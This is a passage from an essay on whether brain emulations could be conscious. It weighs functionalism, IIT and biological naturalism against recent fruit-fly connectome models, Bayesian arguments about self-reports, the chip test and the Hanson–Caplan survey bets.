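Some functionalists share that last concern. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes that a machine has the organisation relevant to consciousness only if its division into parts is intrinsic to it, which rules out an observer's arbitrary relabelling of states. By that standard an ordinary computer "may or may not" qualify, depending on how its hardware and software are organised. So even a functionalist can be unsure whether an emulation would be conscious. Chalmers does seem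 to be right that the memory cells meet his own definition. IIT requires more, and the question is whether there is any evidence that experience requires more too.

The unfolding argument, which Adrien Doerig and colleagues published in 2019, is meant to show that there couldn't be. In the toy case, an engineer could build a row of four copies of the three units, with wires running only from each copy to the next. If the first copy starts with only A on, the four copies will show the four rows of the table. But no unit ever affects itself, even indirectly, so Φ is zero. Tononi and Koch had already pointed out that for any network with feedback, there is a purely feed-forward network that gives approximately the same outputs for the same inputs over a limited number of steps, though it usually needs many more units. They concluded that a feed-forward copy of a person could pass the Turing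 test and be a "perfect" zombie.

Doerig and colleagues used this to argue against the theory. As Albantakis (2025) explains in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, they point out that researchers rely on outward responses, such as what people report. If replacing a system's mechanisms could remove its consciousness without changing its responses, then those mechanisms can't be needed to explain the data.

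Albantakis, who helped develop IIT, objects that this ignores first-person experience. Healthy adults know that they are conscious and can vouch for their own reports, and a theory that succeeds with them can be extended to other cases. Tononi and Koch cite such evidence. A magnetic pulse applied to a conscious person's cortex produces widespread, complicated activity. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia, the response stays local or becomes uniform, as IIT predicts.

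However, sleeping and anaesthetised brains also function differently from waking ones, so a functionalist would expect differences too. To test IIT against functionalism, researchers would need a case where the hardware changed but the function stayed the same, and then the subject's reports would stay the same too. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on IIT to declare emulations unconscious, although IIT could still be true even if nobody can test it.

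Chalmers's view faces the same problem as IIT. He also thinks that inner organisation matters, and the row of four copies is organised differently from the original, with twelve units instead of three and different connections between them. If outward responses are the only admissible evidence, nobody can show that his kind of organisation matters either.

### Biological naturalism

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* defines biological naturalism as the claim that consciousness requires an organic, living substrate. Its best-known current defender is the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who sets it out for researchers in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) and for general readers in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026). He presents it as the likelier view but doesn't claim to have proved it. He emphasises the properties that keep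 an organism alive: metabolism, the continual rebuilding of its own parts, and the brain's regulation of the body's internal condition. He thinks emotions, moods and the basic feeling of being alive arise from that regulation.

The philosopher Ned Block suggests a different property. Neurons carry signals electrically and, at most synapses, pass them on chemically. *Everything and More* (Mandelbaum, 2022) reports Block's 2009 suggestion that this exchange between electrical and chemical formats gives rise to consciousness. Block's *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025) distinguishes the computations a brain performs from the biological mechanisms that perform them, and argues that consciousness may depend on the mechanisms. In Chalmers's replacement story, the exchange between formats would be lost early on, when the surgeons link neighbouring chips digitally and discard the converters.

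One of Block's arguments comes from a 1960 experiment by the psychologist George Sperling. People briefly saw three rows of four letters. If a cue then indicated which row to report, they could name three or four letters from it, whichever row it was. Without a cue, they could name only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that they consciously saw all the letters but had access to only a few, so being conscious can't be the same as being available for report. Other researchers dispute that reading. Even if Block is right, the experiment counts only against theories that define consciousness by access. An emulation would copy the whole visual system, including whatever happens in it when people see letters they can't name.

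The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum doesn't endorse the biological theory, but he takes it seriously and thinks emulation enthusiasts have underestimated how much biology matters. A connectome, or wiring map, leaves out hormones such as testosterone and cortisol, as well as serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals that alter how neurons behave. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, these chemicals can act on every neuron and synapse. Drugs can make a person calm, excited or sleepy within minutes, probably without changing the wiring.

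This is a good argument against anyone who thinks the wiring map is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom didn't think it was, and the most detailed level their workshop favoured includes neurotransmitter concentrations. If serotonin affects when a neuron fires, the modellers can add serotonin to the model. Mandelbaum anticipates this move and calls it "subneural functionalism", the view that the relevant organisation lies below the level of neurons. He replies that it could make emulation infeasible, since in the worst case the model would have to include every molecule. That may be so, but then the obstacle is practical, and a sufficiently detailed emulation would still be conscious.

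Mandelbaum also doubts that an unconscious emulation would behave normally. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings might have no desires and do nothing. But if a model reproduces the signals from the brain to the muscles, its arm will reach for a biscuit whether or not it feels hungry. An emulation that did nothing would be missing something that affects behaviour, and its makers would have to add it.

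The same reply applies to any biological property that affects what the brain does. A biological naturalist therefore needs a property that a more detailed model can't supply, and there are two ways a property could meet that requirement. First, it might affect experience without affecting function. But then nobody could have noticed its effects, because a person who lost it would go on thinking and saying the same things, so it is hard to see why anyone would have reason to believe in it.

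The other way is to say that the property has to be present, not just modelled, which is the better reading of Seth. An emulation can track blood sugar, but it doesn't burn any, and a model of metabolism keeps nothing alive. Searle's comparison with a simulated storm works much better here than it did for understanding, because a simulation of metabolism doesn't carry out the chemistry, just as a simulation of rain doesn't make anything wet. But this reading still needs evidence that experience depends on the chemistry itself and not on the regulation that the chemistry makes possible. Regulation is a function, and an emulation with a simulated body would have it. Everything known to be conscious is alive and also has a nervous system that regulates a body, so we can't tell from the known cases which of the two matters.

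### Which views leave room for conscious machines

Someone can deny that software is ever conscious without rejecting substrate independence. IIT is the clearest example. On this theory, consciousness depends on how the hardware is organised, whatever its material, and a neuromorphic machine with the right physical connections would be conscious.

Searle also allowed that machines could be conscious. He thought that people are machines, and that an artificial one could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He wrote that whether some other chemistry could supply those powers was an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll. His view allows for conscious Martians made of different stuff, but it doesn't imply that any material will do if the organisation is right.

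Of the three views, only biological naturalism holds that no non-biological machine could be conscious, and so rejects substrate independence outright. It rules out neuromorphic chips as well as programs. If a laboratory ever built a living organism, biological naturalism could accept that the organism was conscious, but only because it was alive.

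## What a working emulation could and could not show

Functionalists, supporters of IIT and biological naturalists could watch the same emulation and still disagree about whether it felt anything. Experiments can answer the prior question of whether a computer can do what a brain does at a level of detail that is practical to model. The evidence so far comes from very small brains.

### How far brain models have got

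To copy a brain's function, modellers need to know how its neurons connect and how they behave. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent work on zebrafish larvae brought this down to about $100. Even at that price, a map of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Recording activity is harder. As of September 2025, no method could capture the individual spikes (brief electrical pulses) of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

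*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same research, also reports that a fly has about 500 times as many neurons as the worm, a mouse about 500 times as many as a fly, and a human about 1,200 times as many as a mouse. It estimates that emulating an animal with under a million neurons would probably cost a few hundred million dollars and could happen within the decade. Emulating a mouse would cost at least a billion dollars, and a human at least ten billion. According to the summary, the main barrier is a lack of experimental data, not hardware or algorithms.

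Most of the progress has been with fruit flies. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons from the wiring map of an adult fly's brain. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually leaks the total away, and fires if the total crosses a threshold. All the neurons have the same settings. The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i is

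w(i,j) = W × s(j) × n(i,j)

where n(i,j) is the number of synapses from j to i, and s(j) is +1 if neuron j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. W, the effect of a single synapse, is the model's only free parameter.

When Shiu and colleagues stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) fired. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs. They also stimulated each of 106 types of neuron in the model, then used light to activate the same type in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, 4 also made the fly extend its proboscis.

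The model got 101 of 106 predictions right, or 95%. But only 14 of the cell types had any effect in living flies, so a model that always predicted "no effect" would have scored 87%. The more informative result is that the model identified 10 of those 14. It also missed a cell type called Usnea, which earlier experiments had shown to be important for feeding. Usnea seems to depend on neuropeptides, signalling chemicals that the model leaves out, which is the sort of omission Mandelbaum warned about.

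### Virtual flies with bodies

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. According to *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the fly's brain is mainly Shiu's model, which takes its connections from the wiring map. A model of the visual system feeds into it but has little influence on what the fly does.

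The team set by hand how strongly the virtual world stimulates the senses and how brain activity steers the body. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. The team used only a handful and assigned them to actions such as turning, walking forward and grooming. Controllers trained to imitate real flies then compute the leg movements.

Human Progress quotes an account of the demonstration that gives a figure of 95% accuracy. That figure refers to the 2024 model, which had no body, and matches the 101 correct predictions about the proboscis. It doesn't measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one. The Eon team says the virtual fly largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning, and that the demonstration doesn't prove wiring alone can produce everything a fly does.

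Realistic movement can come entirely from the trained parts. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed this in *The digital sphinx* by connecting the wiring map of a worm to the body of a fly. They fed signals from the fly's 148 body sensors into the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random. They then trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor neuron activity into leg movements, rewarding it for copying real flies. The model walked very realistically, but Brunton and colleagues call it "biologically meaningless" and think a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's.

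The same problem affects many of the fly demonstrations that spread online in September 2026. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined those whose code he could find, and most didn't show a full loop from sensation to movement. The demonstration that gave the post its title seems to show a fly brain playing a rhythm game, but its author said the brain couldn't play any other track and made little use of visual input.

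Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, avoided the problem by training nothing. They simulated 172,433 neurons from a wiring map of one fly's brain and nerve cord, with Shiu's settings unchanged. One fixed rule turned smells and approaching objects into sensory signals, and another turned the firing of leg motor neurons into steps. The virtual fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources behind walls. When they rewired the network, giving each neuron different partners but the same number of connections, the fly reached only 18%. The rules were the same both times, so the difference must come from the wiring.

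The model did less well outside the body. Only 7 of 15 pathways with a known role in behaviour passed every test. The signal for an emergency take-off, for instance, didn't reach the motor neuron for the jump. In a living fly, that signal crosses an electrical junction that the wiring map doesn't include. The signal got through once the researchers added the junction by hand. Smells activated 68% of the cells in a region where 5 to 10% would respond in a living fly. The researchers had to weaken one class of connection to 15% of its original strength to fix this.

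Wiring therefore explains a good deal of simple behaviour in a fly, and modellers can add at least some of what it leaves out. Nobody yet knows whether a human brain has enough scale separation for the same approach to work. But even a perfect model of a person wouldn't settle the main dispute, because Koch already grants that software could copy everything a person says, so he wouldn't need to change his mind about whether it feels anything.

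### Whether an emulation's word would count

Sandberg and Bostrom thought that enough apparent success at emulation would be "persuasive evidence" that minds can exist in different materials. Hanson argues in his Overcoming Bias post *Feels Data Is In* that people already have nearly all the evidence about feeling they will ever get. When someone says "I'm in pain", signals between brain cells produce the words. A faithful copy has the same pattern of signals, so it will say the same thing whether or not it feels pain.

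Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point precisely. Let C mean that the emulation is conscious and R that it reports being conscious. Then

P(C given R) = P(R given C) × P(C) / [P(R given C) × P(C) + P(R given not-C) × P(not-C)]

Suppose someone starts out 60% confident that the emulation is conscious, and thinks there is a 99% chance that it will say so in either case. After hearing the report, that person's confidence should be

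(0.99 × 0.6) / (0.99 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.4) = 0.6

which is where it started. Further reports wouldn't change it either, however eloquent they were.

An emulation's report that it is conscious would be good evidence that the copying had worked, since a badly damaged copy might say nothing intelligible. It could also help rule out canned lines like a video game character's, which Hanson expects researchers to get much better at recognising. But people who think an emulation would feel nothing accept that it would pass any such inspection, so passing would not prove them wrong.

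Hanson accepts that this reasoning would also make other people's reports worthless, and says that people lack such evidence even for their own past feelings. In practice, people assume that others feel because others are so much like themselves, but an emulation is like them only in its organisation. Hanson's own view is that, if he feels, it is simplest to think nearly everything feels something, though he admits there are reasonable objections. Preferring the simplest view doesn't settle whether an emulation feels, though he may be right that testimony can't settle it either.

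A failure might tell people more than a success. Suppose an emulation never works properly until its makers add some biological detail. If a few numbers in the program are enough, as they were for the fly's electrical junction, functionalists can say that the detail was part of the brain's organisation all along. But suppose nothing in the program helped, and the emulation behaved normally only when connected to living tissue. Someone might give this a 2% chance if experience depends only on organisation, and a 20% chance if it depends on biology. If it happened, that person's confidence that software can be conscious should fall from 0.6 to

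(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.4) = 0.13

If emulations worked without any tissue, the same person's confidence should rise only to about 0.65, because both views made that outcome likely.

Not everyone would accept those numbers. A biological naturalist who thinks that metabolism matters for experience, but that a program can imitate its effects on behaviour, would expect emulations to work and so would learn nothing from one that did. A working emulation should matter more to Mandelbaum, who suspects that an emulation without feelings would want nothing and do nothing. If an emulation made breakfast, that would be evidence either that his suspicion is wrong or that the emulation has feelings.

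### The chip test

An emulation made by destroying a brain leaves no living person to compare it with. In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider proposes a test for a living person. Surgeons would replace a part of the brain that supports conscious experience with a chip while the patient stayed awake and described any change. If part of the patient's visual field went missing, the surgeons would try a different chip. If every design failed, silicon might be the wrong material for consciousness. If the patient noticed no loss, Schneider would take this as evidence that chips can support consciousness.

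David Billy Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel replied in 2021 that the test has an "audience problem". It is meant for people who suspect that a chip could do a neuron's job without supporting experience. If they are right, a patient with a perfect chip could lose some experience and still report no change, because the rest of the brain would receive the same signals as before. People with this suspicion therefore have no reason to trust the patient's report.

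Being the patient would not obviously help either. A patient who woke from the operation, looked at an apple and judged it as red as ever would be in the same position as Joe in Chalmers's story of fading experience. The chip test should therefore convince people who already agree with Chalmers that a rational person couldn't be so wrong about his own experience. An em that remembered its biological life and noticed no difference would raise the same problem.

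If a patient did report a loss, that would show that the chip wasn't sending the rest of the brain the right signals, a functional fault that a better design might fix. Repeated failures would be more interesting, for the same reason that an emulation that needed living tissue would be. Even if everyone accepted a success, it would apply only to chips that replace neurons in a brain. A supporter of IIT could accept the result and still deny that an emulation on an ordinary computer was conscious.

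### What people would believe

The public might come to treat emulations as conscious whether or not philosophers had settled the question. Hanson and Caplan tried to agree on a bet about this, starting from a set of online surveys that *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner 2007) reported. The surveys used 13 characters, which made 78 possible pairs. Each survey took one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans, and asked which character in each pair had more of it. Seven of the characters were living humans, including a fetus, an adult woman, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondents themselves. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet.

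Gray and colleagues analysed 2,399 completed surveys, which covered these capacities and six personal judgements, such as which character people liked more. They looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together and found two groups, which they named Experience and Agency. Experience included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. Agency included self-control, memory and planning, and accounted for 8%. The robot scored close to 0 for Experience on a scale from 0 to 1.

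Hanson thought that Kismet scored low because people didn't think it capable of pain, rage or desire. He argued that ems would be more articulate than most humans and would soon convince people that they had such capacities. Caplan's 2017 Econlib post quotes Hanson's offer to bet $10,000 at even odds on a larger survey that included fictional robots like those in *Westworld*. Hanson expected people to see these characters as creatures they should avoid hurting.

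Caplan declined. He put little weight on any single paper, and he thought kind survey answers would be a poor predictor of behaviour, since most people who endorse vegetarianism still eat meat. He offered to bet instead that no country with more than 10 million people would give an AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States would not extend the constitutional ban on slavery to AIs. Hanson would pay Caplan up front, and Caplan would owe Hanson if either change happened while both men were alive.

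In *How Conscious Is Your Robot?*, Caplan took the robot's score to mean that most people don't think it is conscious at all, and pointed out that even "a dead body" scored higher. He offered to bet up to $500 that an em would score below 0.6 for Experience in a repeat of the survey, where a fetus scores about 0.5. Hanson didn't like those terms, and they hadn't agreed on others when Caplan wrote the post.

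Caplan's reading goes beyond the data. Respondents only compared the characters with one another, and Gray and colleagues rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1, according to their supporting material. A score near 0 therefore puts the robot at or near the bottom of these 13 characters, but it doesn't show that people thought it had no experience. Respondents also read about a woman who had recently died and were asked to draw on their own beliefs about people who have passed away, so they weren't rating a dead body. Seventy per cent of them were Christian, and many may have had her soul in mind.

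The Experience score doesn't measure how conscious the public thinks something is. Hunger had the strongest link to Experience, which may be why God scored low. The survey also had a question about consciousness, described as being capable of "having experiences and being aware of things", and the answers were linked almost as closely to Agency as to Experience. Hanson's reading has a different weakness. Kismet communicated in babbles and facial expressions, so its score is weak evidence of how people would rate a machine that could argue with them.

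The survey measures which things people believe have minds, and both men offered to bet on what people would believe or do. Either could win such a bet and still be wrong about whether ems feel anything, because people might grow fond of machines that feel nothing or keep exploiting machines that suffer.

### Acting without an answer

People who build emulations have to decide how to treat them before anyone knows whether they are conscious. In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposed assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. An emulated mouse would get the same protection as a laboratory mouse. Sandberg thought it better to protect a model that feels nothing than to mistreat one that can suffer.

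This rule is easy to accept for mice, since turning off the pain pathways in a program takes little effort. It would demand much more in Hanson's world of ems, where treating each copy as a person could mean never deleting any of them. If the copies felt nothing, people would be making large sacrifices for no one's benefit. The rule also leaves open how much of a brain a model has to include before it counts as an emulation. Eon's fly is a doubtful case because it has no hunger and only a few of a fly's behaviours. The company may produce a harder case, since it plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.
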